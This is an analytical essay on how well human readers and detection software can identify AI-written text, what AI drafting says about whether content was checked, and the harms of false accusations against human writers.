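Picking out the AI-written essay from a pair is easier than judging one essay alone. UC San Diego Today's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* describes an experiment in which teachers and students read pairs of essays, one by a high school student and one by ChatGPT, and had to say which was which. Teachers were right about 70% of the time and students 62%, where guessing would give 50%. A real marker has no such pair to compare and doesn't know in advance that one of the essays is AI-written.

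The most realistic test took place at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, set up accounts for 33 fake psychology students and submitted 63 unedited exam entries written by GPT-4. The markers did not know about the experiment. They flagged four of the 63 entries, so 94% passed unnoticed, and only two of the flags mentioned AI. On average, the AI entries also earned grades about half a degree classification above those of real students.

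The markers had reason to suspect AI use, because ChatGPT was constantly in the news and the department's guidance told them to look for answers that seemed "too good to be true". The number of false alarms they raised is unknown, because some of the 1,134 real submissions may also have contained AI text.

No More Marking's *Can teachers spot a ChatGPT essay?* describes a much larger test. The company added eight ChatGPT essays, copied out by hand, to a writing assessment of about 50,000 Year 4 primary school pupils. It told the teachers about the eight essays and offered a prize for finding one. Different teachers judged these essays 112 times and flagged them twice. Across the whole assessment, teachers raised 107 flags, of which 105 were wrong. Two essays by children got four flags each, more than any ChatGPT essay.

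Readers did little better at spotting AI-written text in more recent studies. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 experiments published in 2025 and 2026. Average accuracy was 58% in those that used application statements, manuscripts and academic essays, which readers take as evidence of a writer's competence. Twenty experienced surgeons who read full manuscripts in their own field were right 54% of the time. Some readers did far better, such as two raters of applications to a physical therapy program, who identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

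### Why the results differ so much

| Readers | What they had to do | AI share | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent AI users (Russell and colleagues) | Label every article | 50% | 86.9% | 5.6% |
| People who don't write with AI (Russell and colleagues) | Label every article | 50% | 56.7% | about 52% |
| Trainee teachers (Fleckenstein and colleagues) | Label every essay | 50% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
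| Experienced teachers (Fleckenstein and colleagues) | Label every essay | 50% | 37.8% | 27.0% |
| Exam markers (Scarfe and colleagues) | Mark as usual | 5% | 6% | unknown |
| Primary school teachers (No More Marking) | Judge quality, with a prize for finding AI | under 0.1% | 2% | under 1% |

Part of the gap comes from the task. Someone who has to label every text as AI or human would catch about half the AI texts by flipping a coin, but exam markers flag nothing by default, so they would catch almost none by guessing. The detection rates of 6% at Reading and 45.1% among trainee teachers therefore can't be compared directly, and the Reading markers may have been no worse at telling AI text from human text. They still missed far more of it, and ordinary review is much more like marking exams than labeling every text.

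Experience with AI is the best-supported factor, because the frequent users and the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study judged the same 60 articles. Experience is still confounded with selection and occupation, since most of the frequent users were professional editors or writers. Using AI often is probably not enough to make someone good at spotting its text, because one of the four readers who did badly used chatbots daily, but for work other than writing. Brief training may not be enough either. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, training people to spot text from GPT-3, an older model, raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

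There is only weak evidence that longer AI-written texts are easier to spot, even though they contain more clues. The articles in Russell and colleagues' study averaged roughly 600 to 800 words. At Reading, the markers flagged four sets of 200-word answers but none of the 17 essays, which were about 1,500 words long. The surgeons did little better than chance on manuscripts of about 2,500 words. Length may mainly help readers who know what to look for.

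The evidence on whether a warning helps is mixed. In one experiment that Ramos reviewed, people chatted with a partner who might be an AI. Those who knew this in advance identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, against 52% for those who didn't. But the experiment involved only 21 people, and a live conversation is different from a report. The primary school teachers were warned and offered a prize, and they still missed nearly everything.

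They probably had difficulty because so little of the text was AI-written. A teacher who knows that eight essays in 50,000 are fake has good reason to assume that any given essay is real, and to want strong evidence before flagging it. The same reasoning applies less strongly when the share is 5%. In most of the other experiments, about half the texts were AI-written, so readers had reason to be much more suspicious.

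The frequent users also spent five to seven and a half minutes on each article and had to write a paragraph defending every verdict. Few managers read this carefully. Tiredness may matter too. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that people judging short news items improved over the first 15 to 20 and got worse after about 30. I would not rely much on that finding, because the paper reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants who each made at least five, which is impossible, since that would require at least 5,270 judgments.

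None of these experiments varied time, length and AI share separately, so it isn't possible to say how much each one contributes.

### What knowing the author adds

Unlike these readers, the manager with the smooth report has four years of the colleague's notes to compare it with. The Reading exams and the primary school essays were anonymous. No More Marking points out that a teacher may well be more likely to notice a sudden change in a familiar pupil's style or standard, and that its test did not examine this.

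Many teachers already rely on such changes in a student's writing. In *Can English Teachers Detect AI?* (2026), an article in the school newspaper IHS Voice, a teacher explains that writing that doesn't match a student's assessed level will "raise alarm bells". In *Beyond Detection*, Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov (2025) recommend collecting short pieces of unassisted writing in class so that instructors can recognize when later work departs from a student's voice. This advice is sensible, but they don't test whether it works.

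No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of a baseline on how well people detect ordinary AI text. The closest is the pilot that compared students' assignments with their earlier work, but it used software instead of human readers and concerned essays bought from people. In other experiments, acquaintances judge deliberate imitations of someone they know, which is a different and harder task.

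A baseline could plausibly help teachers both avoid wrongly flagging students' own work and catch AI essays. The experienced teachers wrongly flagged 37% of the strong student essays, presumably because the essays seemed too good for a student. A teacher who knew that a student always writes well would have less reason to flag her essay, and might catch a weak AI essay from her because it would be worse than her usual work. But a baseline would not help with a weak AI essay from a weak student, since there would be no mismatch.

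Having old samples to compare could also do harm, even when the samples are in the right genre. It might make readers more suspicious of everything, so that they catch more AI drafts but also raise more false alarms.

To separate these effects, a study would need writers who each supply several supervised samples and a new piece in the same genre, along with an AI draft of that new piece from an ordinary prompt. It would then assign readers at random to one of three groups:

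1. Readers who see only the new document.
2. Readers who also see the writer's real earlier samples.
3. Readers who also see samples that they believe are the writer's but that come from someone else.

If readers given false samples became as suspicious as those given real ones, knowing the writer's usual style would not explain their suspicion. The honest documents should include some that differ from the writer's usual style for innocent reasons, such as help from an editor. Otherwise the study would make the cue look more reliable than it is. The researchers would also have to report catches and false alarms separately.

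Reading samples of someone's writing is not the same as knowing them. A school could test whether teachers judge essays better when they know the students by giving each teacher named essays from their own class and from a parallel class.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose that a baseline raises the share of AI drafts caught from 58% to 70%. A common rule of thumb for the number of AI drafts that each group must judge is

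n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. This gives the study about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Here p is 0.64 and d is 0.12, so n is about 256. If half the documents are AI-written, each group has to make about 500 judgments. With a realistic share of 5%, it has to make more than 5,000, and more still because judgments by the same reader aren't independent. This is one reason why researchers use so much more AI text than a reviewer would normally meet.

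### Do readers know when they are right?

Readers mostly don't notice. In Fleckenstein and colleagues' study, experienced teachers reported average confidence of about 80% but were right about 55% of the time. Trainees reported about 77% and were right about half the time. Neither group was more confident when right than when wrong. They were less confident when they called an essay AI-written than when they called it a student's, which suggests some caution about accusing anyone, but this caution was also unrelated to whether they were right. UC San Diego Today reports that when people compared pairs of essays, those who thought they could spot the chatbot's work did no better than those who were less sure.

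In Russell and colleagues' study, the readers who were close to guessing rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The frequent users, who were right about 95% of the time on the same articles, averaged 4.39. It would therefore be very hard to pick the more accurate of two such readers by how confident they sounded.

The frequent users had some sense of when the task got harder. Their average confidence fell to 4.21 for the batch with o1-pro articles, and in the humanized batch they gave 15.1% of their verdicts the lowest confidence rating. So a drop in an experienced reader's confidence may be informative, even if the overall level is not.

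Confidence may be a poor guide partly because readers often can't say what they are reacting to. Velasquez and Teston (2026), in *It's Giving AI*, asked 76 people to read research abstracts of uncertain authorship and explain their guesses. They describe these guesses as resting on "felt sense", a hunch people have before they can put it into words. One participant attributed their guess to the language pattern and added, "It's hard to say exactly what tipped me off." Some participants became uneasy about their own assumptions once they had to say them aloud. The study did not measure accuracy, but it suggests that the manager could take the simple precaution of writing down which passages seem wrong, and why, before deciding what they mean.

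## Whether AI drafting means the content went unchecked

Even if the manager is right that an AI drafted his colleague's report, he can't learn much from the prose about whether she checked it. If she compared every figure with the pump logs and found no mistakes, she had no reason to change the text, so it would read the same as if she had never opened it.

### Four cases

Who drafted a document and whether anyone checked it are separate questions, so there are four cases:

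| | Somebody checked it | Nobody checked it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted | The colleague has a chatbot write the report, then compares every figure with the logs. | She submits the chatbot's draft as it stands. |
| Human-written | She writes the report herself and compares every figure with the logs. | She writes it herself and copies in last year's figures from memory. |

An unchecked human-written report can be just as wrong as an unchecked AI draft. But it sounds like its author, so a manager who judges reports by their style has no reason to open the logs.

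Careful people also use AI. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) state in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* that they used GPT-6.1 to improve the language of parts of their paper and reviewed and verified all the AI-assisted content. Their statement is the only evidence readers have of that review. At the other extreme, the New York lawyer Steven Feldman filed a brief in June 2025 that cited at least 13 nonexistent cases, as the federal judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

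A mismatch is evidence about who drafted a document. If checking leaves no trace in an AI draft's style, then

P(unchecked AI draft | mismatch) = P(AI draft | mismatch) × P(unchecked | AI draft)

The last term is the share of all AI drafts that nobody checks. If that share is one in six, then even if the manager is certain that an AI wrote the report, the chance that nobody checked it is only 17%.

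People who read a draft closely tend to reword sentences they would never have written, so unchecked drafts are probably further from their authors' usual style on average. But the connection is loose. Someone might verify every number and leave the wording alone, or spend an hour rewriting the draft in their own style without checking the numbers.

### When AI style went with carelessness

In the first year or so after ChatGPT appeared, AI text and a lack of care did seem to go together. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, studied peer reviews at four AI conferences. They treated the reviews as a mixture:

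(1 − α)P + αQ

"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimates how much of the text in peer reviews is AI-generated. It compares the adjectives in human-written reviews with those in reviews that a model generated for the same kind of paper, then finds the mix of the two that best fits the new reviews. For ICLR 2024, a large machine learning conference, the estimate was 10.6% of sentences, up from 1.6% the year before. Using ChatGPT only to proofread human reviews hardly raised the estimate, so it mostly reflects heavier use than proofreading.

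The estimated share of AI text was higher in reviews that:

- came in within three days of the deadline
- had a self-rated confidence of 2 or lower out of 5
- did not contain "et al.", a rough sign that the reviewer cited no literature
- came from reviewers who replied less often in the discussion with the paper's authors.

Liang and colleagues found only slightly more AI text in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which is weak evidence that rushed reviewers left the whole job to ChatGPT. Their method estimates the share of AI text in a large group of reviews but can't identify which ones contain it. It also can't distinguish a reviewer who had ChatGPT do everything from one who read the paper, noted some criticisms and had ChatGPT write them up. The researchers simulated the second case and found that it could largely account for their estimates. They also don't claim that using ChatGPT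 caused reviewers to cite less, since those reviewers might have cited little without it.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers instead of reviews, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers identified probable AI use from the words in each abstract. They then measured how complex the writing was, mainly by the length of its words and sentences, and checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with them. The same reversal appeared when they counted present participial clauses, the construction that GPT-4o used at five times the human rate, and when they used reviewers'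 scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

This is fairly good evidence that elaborate AI prose was once associated with weaker work. The researchers say their method almost certainly misses authors who edit AI text heavily, so their AI-assisted group overrepresents people who left the model's wording mostly unchanged. For a manager this is almost an advantage, since lightly edited drafts are the most likely to sound unlike their authors. But reaching a journal within 18 months is a crude measure of quality, and it doesn't directly measure whether the authors had checked their work.

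Made-up references are a better measure of unchecked content, because anyone who looks one up finds that it doesn't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to real publications. Real references can also fail to match, for reasons such as odd formatting or a source that no database covers, so the researchers took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. On arXiv, papers with stronger signs of AI writing had more references that did not exist, which is the most direct evidence that AI style and unchecked content occur together.

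Checking is also a matter of degree. Zhao and colleagues expected to find a few papers full of invented references, but mostly found papers with one or two among many real ones. Experiments between 2023 and 2025 had found that models invented 20% to 91% of the references they suggested. The rates in actual papers are much lower, so many authors must either catch most of the invented references or use AI for wording and find their references elsewhere.

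Other outcomes show a weaker link or none. *MELD* (2026), which tests a new AI detector, found that conference acceptance rates were roughly flat across the 90% of papers whose abstracts scored lowest for AI, and lower only in the top 10%. Peer reviews that the detector flagged gave much the same ratings as those it did not. Health informatics papers written with AI assistance had similar visibility and impact to comparison papers, according to *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026). These results don't show whether anyone checked the content, but they make it harder to treat every AI-sounding text as poor work.

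Part of the early link may also come from who took up AI first. Chen, He and colleagues followed 71,133 scientists and compared those whose abstracts showed fewer signs of AI than expected with those whose abstracts showed at least as many as expected. Before 2023, when neither group could have been using ChatGPT much, the first group already relied more on older work and returned more often to sources they had cited before. The study doesn't measure carefulness, but the groups could have differed in that beforehand too. If hurried people were the first to use chatbots for their writing, AI style would have been a sign of hurry for a while, but it would become a less reliable one as other people started using them.

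### AI drafting becomes ordinary

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that 89% of biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a large open archive, showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing by December 2025.

Their method starts from 379 words that became much more common after ChatGPT. One is "these". From the trend between 2018 and 2022, they expected it in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. If β is the share of abstracts with AI help, then

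q = (1 − β) × h + β × m

where q is the share of all abstracts that contain the word, h is the share of human-written ones that do, and m is the share of AI-assisted ones that do. Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't be more than 1. That gives a minimum for β:

β ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h) = 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 0.25

So at least a quarter of the abstracts had AI help. The researchers then repeated this with large sets of marker words, counting a paper if it contained any of them. Nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one word from a large set, so m is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. In simulations, it was always within two percentage points.

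The estimate depends on the old trends continuing, and some authors may have picked up AI vocabulary from their reading. It also counts any use of AI, even to edit a paragraph or two. In extracts of equal length, the share was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods sections, so authors seem to use AI less where they describe what they did. Across countries, the share for 2025 as a whole ranged from 28% of papers with a first author in the UK to 85% of those with a first author in South Korea.

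Economists use AI in their writing less than biomedical researchers do, but their use has risen quickly. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, ran economics papers through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, using credits granted by the company. Pangram classified text as AI in almost none of the papers from 2022. It now classifies at least one 300-word window as AI in almost half of those on arXiv and roughly a quarter of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Most of the rise came in 2025. Using a different method, Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that AI had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers by September 2024.

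Evidence of unchecked work has also grown, but from a far lower level. An audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found a made-up reference in about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). That is about 0.4% of papers, while around nine in ten biomedical papers show signs of AI.

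The true figure is probably higher. Topaz's team identified 4,046 made-up references in papers published over about three years, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. According to Practical Neurology, the audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many made-up references it missed. Zhao and colleagues instead count a statistical excess. They found that the share of papers with at least one made-up reference had risen by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the archive. Even 23 points is well below the share of papers that now show signs of AI.

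These figures show that AI-sounding prose is now far more common than unchecked references, the one kind of unchecked content that researchers can count. They do not show that most AI-assisted papers are sound, because an author can look up every reference and never test whether the argument makes sense.

### Polished wording and generated substance

An author may ask an AI to supply ideas or only to improve the wording, and the results can sound alike. Some conferences allow reviewers to polish their reviews with AI but not to have it write them. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors could enforce such a rule. They took 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had several models produce reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. These are Pangram's results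 on the harder part of their collection, which used newer models and more varied prompts:

| How the review came about | Source of the judgments | Share that Pangram labeled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | Human | 0% |
| A person wrote it and an AI polished it | Human | 3.1% |
| An AI expanded a person's key points | Mostly human | 92.6% |
| An AI wrote it from the paper and the guidelines | AI | 97.0% |

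Pangram handles light polishing quite well, but when a person supplies the criticisms and an AI writes them up, it wrongly labels nearly all of the reviews "AI" instead of "mixed". The company had estimated that 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated, and Saha and colleagues argue that many of these may have had substantial human input.

When an AI expands a reviewer's key points into a full review, it is hard to tell whether the reviewer checked the result. The reviewer has presumably read the paper and stands by the main criticisms. But in the experiment, the AI turned about 160 words of key points into about 680 words of review, so most of the detail came from the model, and the reviewer may not have read that detail.

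Even polishing a draft with AI can introduce unverified content. Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes added new points to a review when asked only to improve its grammar and clarity. This happened more when the prompt included the paper itself, lacked an instruction to preserve the content, or set a word limit above the length of the draft. A reviewer who wrote the whole draft herself and asked for a light edit could therefore submit a criticism she never made. Readers who know her writing might find the added sentence no more suspicious than the polished ones around it.

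The 3.1% error rate also matters for long documents. Most of the reviews fit into a single Pangram window, while a 12,000-word economics paper contains about 40 windows of 300 words. If an author had an AI polish the whole paper, and each window independently had a 3.1% chance of being wrongly labeled "AI", the chance of at least one wrong label would be about 70%. This is only a rough illustration, because windows by one author aren't independent and Saha and colleagues warn against extrapolating from reviews to whole papers. Still, Goldsmith-Pinkham's count of papers with at least one flagged window probably includes some where the economist did all the thinking.

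Other detectors are worse at separating wording from substance. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoNUTS*, built a collection of 315,535 peer reviews and labeled each by where its content came from, regardless of later style edits. Two-thirds of the reviews with human content had gone through an AI for translation or polishing. FastDetectGPT, a widely used open detector, classified 53% of the human-content reviews as AI-generated. The researchers also asked general-purpose models to judge content and ignore style, but the reasoning they read from two of these models often relied on style anyway, citing features such as overly polished transitions.

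A detector that they trained for this task did much better, wrongly flagging 1.3% of human content and catching 96.9% of AI content in reviews from the same collection. So software can separate wording from substance to some extent, at least within one genre. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) raise the same problem for other kinds of writing, noting that uses of AI an organization may want to encourage, such as grammar correction, can be difficult to separate from other uses.

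AI-detection software can't determine whether anyone checked the content. A reviewer might have an AI generate ten criticisms, then test each one against the paper herself and keep only the four that are valid. A perfect detector would correctly flag her review as containing AI content, even though she had checked everything in it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative assumptions. A reviewer receives 1,000 documents, of which 100 contain unverified AI content, 500 are AI-drafted and checked, and 400 are human-written. She flags every document in which she notices a register mismatch.

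| Type of document | Number | Share with a noticed mismatch | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified AI content | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| AI-drafted and checked | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| Human-written | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 28% | 280 |

Of her 280 flags, 60 (21%) are correct. She misses another 40 documents that contain unverified AI content, so her detection rate is 60%. That rate is generous for ordinary review, since exam markers at Reading flagged only 6% of AI entries.

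The likelihood ratio measures how much a flag should change her mind. It is the share of bad documents that she flags, divided by the share of all other documents that she flags:

0.60 / (220 / 900) ≈ 2.5

Before she reads a document, the chance that it contains unverified AI content is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by about 2.5, which raises the chance to about 21%. The flag is still useful, because she would find unverified AI content about twice as often by checking flagged documents as by checking documents at random.

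Register mismatch is a much better sign of AI drafting than of unchecked content. She notices a mismatch in 260 of the 600 AI-drafted documents (43%) and in 5% of the human-written ones, a likelihood ratio of nearly 9. An AI drafted 93% of the documents she flags. Among AI drafts alone, a mismatch is only 1.5 times as common in the unchecked ones (60% against 40%). So when she flags a document, she is nearly always right that an AI was involved, but wrong about four times in five that nobody checked it. If someone later confirms that an AI drafted a document she flagged, she may feel vindicated even if it had been checked.

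Suppose instead that AI drafting is still unusual among careful people, as it may have been in 2023. There are again 100 documents with unverified AI content, but only 40 are AI-drafted and checked, and 860 are human-written. With the same rates of noticing, the reviewer raises 60 + 16 + 43 = 119 flags, and about half of them are correct. The likelihood ratio is about 9. Her flags are less reliable in the first example only because more careful people draft with AI, since her rates of noticing and the number of unverified documents are the same in both.

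The result also depends on how often people check AI drafts. If half of the 600 AI drafts went unchecked, 320 reports would be flagged, and 56% of those flags would be right. A manager whose staff rarely read what their chatbots produce should therefore take a mismatch much more seriously than one whose staff usually do. To judge how seriously to take it, a manager would have to investigate some AI-drafted reports that had not seemed suspicious.

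### When odd style led to a fault

In Feldman's case, a difference in style helped a judge find a fault, but it was Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, who reported the invented cases in Feldman's June brief to the court. MacMull also reported eight real cases that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. He pointed out that the brief had a three-page introduction followed by a second, largely duplicate one, which made it more likely that Feldman had used AI.

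Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. Feldman's response, filed on July 11, 2025, quoted Ray Bradbury at length and compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient libraries. Three days later he filed a letter whose first paragraph was a nine-line run-on sentence full of mistakes. Failla wrote in her July 2025 order that the two documents "differed markedly" in style and that this led her to examine the response more closely. She found a quotation that Feldman appeared to take from *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known case about lawyers who cited fake cases. The words do not appear in that decision, and a Google search traced them to a 2023 article on a law firm's website.

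Judge Failla had a much better baseline than most managers do, because both documents were filings by the same lawyer to the same court, three days apart. But the case is weak evidence that style alone can lead a reader to errors. Failla already knew that Feldman had cited invented cases, so she had good reason to check his next filing however it was written. The quotation was also real text attributed to the wrong source, and she did not determine in her order whether an AI put it there. When Feldman cited another nonexistent case in August, MacMull found it, again by looking at the citation.

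In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Feldman's client, citing the lawyer's "unchecked, AI-generated submissions", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). She wrote that the court does not oppose using AI for legal research and writing, but she objected that Feldman refused to verify what he filed.

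No published study appears to have measured whether reviewers who notice a mismatch find more real errors. The nearest evidence is about what makes readers suspicious. Of the 36 marketplace reviews in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* that expressed suspicion, eight pointed to prose style and two to factual errors. The reviews came from casual readers who may never have checked any facts, so these counts are weak evidence of how many errors the books contained.

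Reviewers look harder at documents they distrust, so they will find more errors in them even if those documents are no worse than the rest. Failla found the misattributed quotation because she searched for it, and an equally close reading of other lawyers' filings might have found faults there too. A study would need to avoid this bias, for example by having reviewers first record which documents seem unlike their authors. Other people, who don't know which documents were flagged, would then check a random sample of both groups with equal care. They would also need drafting records to tell which errors came from an AI. With the numbers assumed in the first example above, they would find unverified AI content in about 21% of the flagged documents and 6% of the others.

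## False alarms and false reassurance

If the colleague wrote her smooth report herself and checked every figure, her manager's suspicion is a false alarm, and she suffers most of the harm. If she instead submits an unchecked AI draft that reads well, or reads like her, and he approves it, the error is a miss. People who are wrongly accused complain, but a miss usually goes unnoticed until somebody relies on a wrong figure.

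### How often people suspect human writing

The most direct measurement of wrongful suspicion by people, not software, comes from Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*. In three online experiments with 940 American adults in all, each participant read four press releases on the profiles of fictional freelancers and rated how likely it was that AI had generated each one. People had written all of them. The researchers varied the names and photos on the profiles:

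| Experiment | Profiles compared | Share of press releases judged AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men / women | 42.2% / 35.3% |
| Race | White / Black | 40.2% / 37.2% |
| Nationality | East Asian / white American | 42.0% / 35.1% |

The difference by gender was statistically significant, but the difference by race was not. The difference by nationality was significant at first but disappeared once the analysis took writing style into account. All three differences were small compared with the overall rate, since participants suspected more than a third of the human texts regardless of whose name was on them.

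The study's design pushed that rate up. The survey told participants that the freelancers might have used AI, and the researchers had edited half the press releases to arouse suspicion, adding wordy sentences and swapping common words for rarer ones ("friendly villagers" became "affable villagers"). So the figures describe readers already alert to possible AI use. The primary school teachers, who were mainly judging quality, wrongly flagged under 1% of essays.

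Other readers who were looking for AI text did no better. In a 2025 study that Ramos reviewed, 63 university lecturers recognized 64% of human-written academic excerpts as human. Participants in a Japanese web survey recognized human text only 31.5% of the time, according to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), while a statistical analysis of style classified the same material correctly 99.8% of the time.

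It is harder to find out how often suspicion leads to an accusation. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Some of them may in fact have used AI, and detection software may have prompted the false accusations against others.

Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino ones reported a false accusation. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It*, complains that people start demanding proof of human authorship when Black writers succeed. Kadoma and colleagues found no racial difference in their experiment, but that doesn't rule out bias in accusations. Their Black freelancers were all men with names that Americans associate with high social status, and participants never had to decide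 whether to accuse anyone. Bias could affect whose essay a teacher questions or whose explanation the teacher believes.

### Which writers are most exposed

Much of the concern about second-language writers goes back to a test of AI detectors recounted in *Who Wrote This?* (2026). Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors labeled 61.3% of the essays AI-generated. That figure fell to 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, so AI help made them look more human. Liang's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) also describes the reverse test, in which simplifying the word choices in American eighth-graders' essays made the detectors flag more of them. This suggests that the detectors were reacting to plain vocabulary.

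That test dates from 2023, and results now depend heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used manuscripts from the editing company Wordvice, which employs one of them. On manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. After a human editor revised the manuscripts, one detector's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% and another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, though the author and the content stayed the same. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two leading commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely gave an "AI" verdict on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both made more errors when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use.

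The problem also varies by language. Detectors often treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and learners of English tend to write predictably. But *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that in Czech, non-native speakers' essays were less predictable on average than native speakers'.

None of this shows how human readers treat second-language prose, and Kadoma and colleagues changed only the name and photo, not the English. Readers may well make different errors from software. Many teachers take mistakes as a sign of a human writer, so they may be fairly unlikely to suspect a learner's ordinary prose. The risk of suspicion rises when that prose improves. An error-free report from a colleague who usually leaves out "a" and "the" is a clear mismatch in competence level, but she may simply have paid an editor. One student surveyed by Morgenstern and colleagues remarked that if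 someone's writing is "too good", people will get skeptical and call it AI.

Academics who closely follow the conventions of their field also risk being wrongly suspected of using AI. Karnaukh, in *Your Text Looks Like from GPT* (2026), argues that training, editing and peer review teach researchers shared norms of structure and tone, and that language models learn the same norms from the resulting papers. Careful academic prose and AI output therefore become similar, and Karnaukh expects wrongful suspicion to continue even if detectors improve.

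Karnaukh's study analyzes online accounts by researchers and students who say that others mistook their writing for AI output. It treats such cases as possible examples of epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people by giving them too little credit as sources of knowledge. People who post such accounts are self-selected, so the study can't show how common the experience is.

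Formulaic writing also attracts suspicion outside universities. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, all six accusations against computer security books concerned guides to CompTIA's IT certification exams. Such guides follow the published exam objectives, so they are bound to resemble one another.

An unusual style doesn't protect a writer from suspicion either. In Morgenstern and colleagues' survey, some students took grammatical errors as a sign of AI, while others took a lack of errors as a sign. Some looked for flowery language and others for plain words. When readers disagree this much, almost any style will seem suspicious to some of them.

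### What wrongful suspicion costs

In *I've been mistaken for a chatbot* (2024), the scientist Lizzie Wolkovich describes the reviews of her paper, which included a new analysis of plant-grafting experiments. One reviewer sent 150 words saying that ChatGPT had written the paper. The editor was unsure but called the writing style "unusual", without explaining how. Wolkovich had not used ChatGPT to write any of the manuscript.

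Within two days she had started a file of evidence from the paper's version history, including notes to herself such as "finally writing!" She also thought about comparing the paper with ones she wrote before ChatGPT existed. Then she realized she would be spending her time trying to prove she was not a chatbot, which struck her as a bad outcome.

The two sides disagreed about what the reviewer had said. The journal allowed authors to use ChatGPT if they declared it, and the reviewer wrote that there was nothing wrong with using help. But Wolkovich had declared nothing, so she took the remark as an accusation of fraud.

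Wolkovich published her account on a statistics blog, where two commenters called her prose idiosyncratic. One of them thought one of her sentences resembled the output of an older language model. If they are right, the reviewer may have noticed something real about her style but mistaken its cause. A reader who knew her earlier papers might not have made that mistake.

Freelancers can lose work when detectors wrongly flag their writing. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client ran her writing sample through several detectors and told her that they had flagged it, though McGraw had written it all herself. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the result, while the client says she chose another writer for experience and fit.

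*You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts the case of Jerry Falade, whose first crime novel drew a two-book offer reportedly worth more than two million dollars. People who had read the manuscript began saying that it looked like AI, and within days Falade's agents withdrew it because they could no longer establish how it had been written. Falade denies using AI and says nobody asked him anything. Nothing has been proved either way, so his case can't be counted as a false alarm, but it shows that suspicion can end a deal before anyone has settled the facts.

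Kadoma and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Participants who did not suspect AI rated their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at around 70 to 80 out of 100, while those who strongly suspected it rated theirs at around 40. Suspicion may not have caused the whole difference, because a participant who disliked a press release could have suspected AI for that reason and would not have hired its writer anyway.

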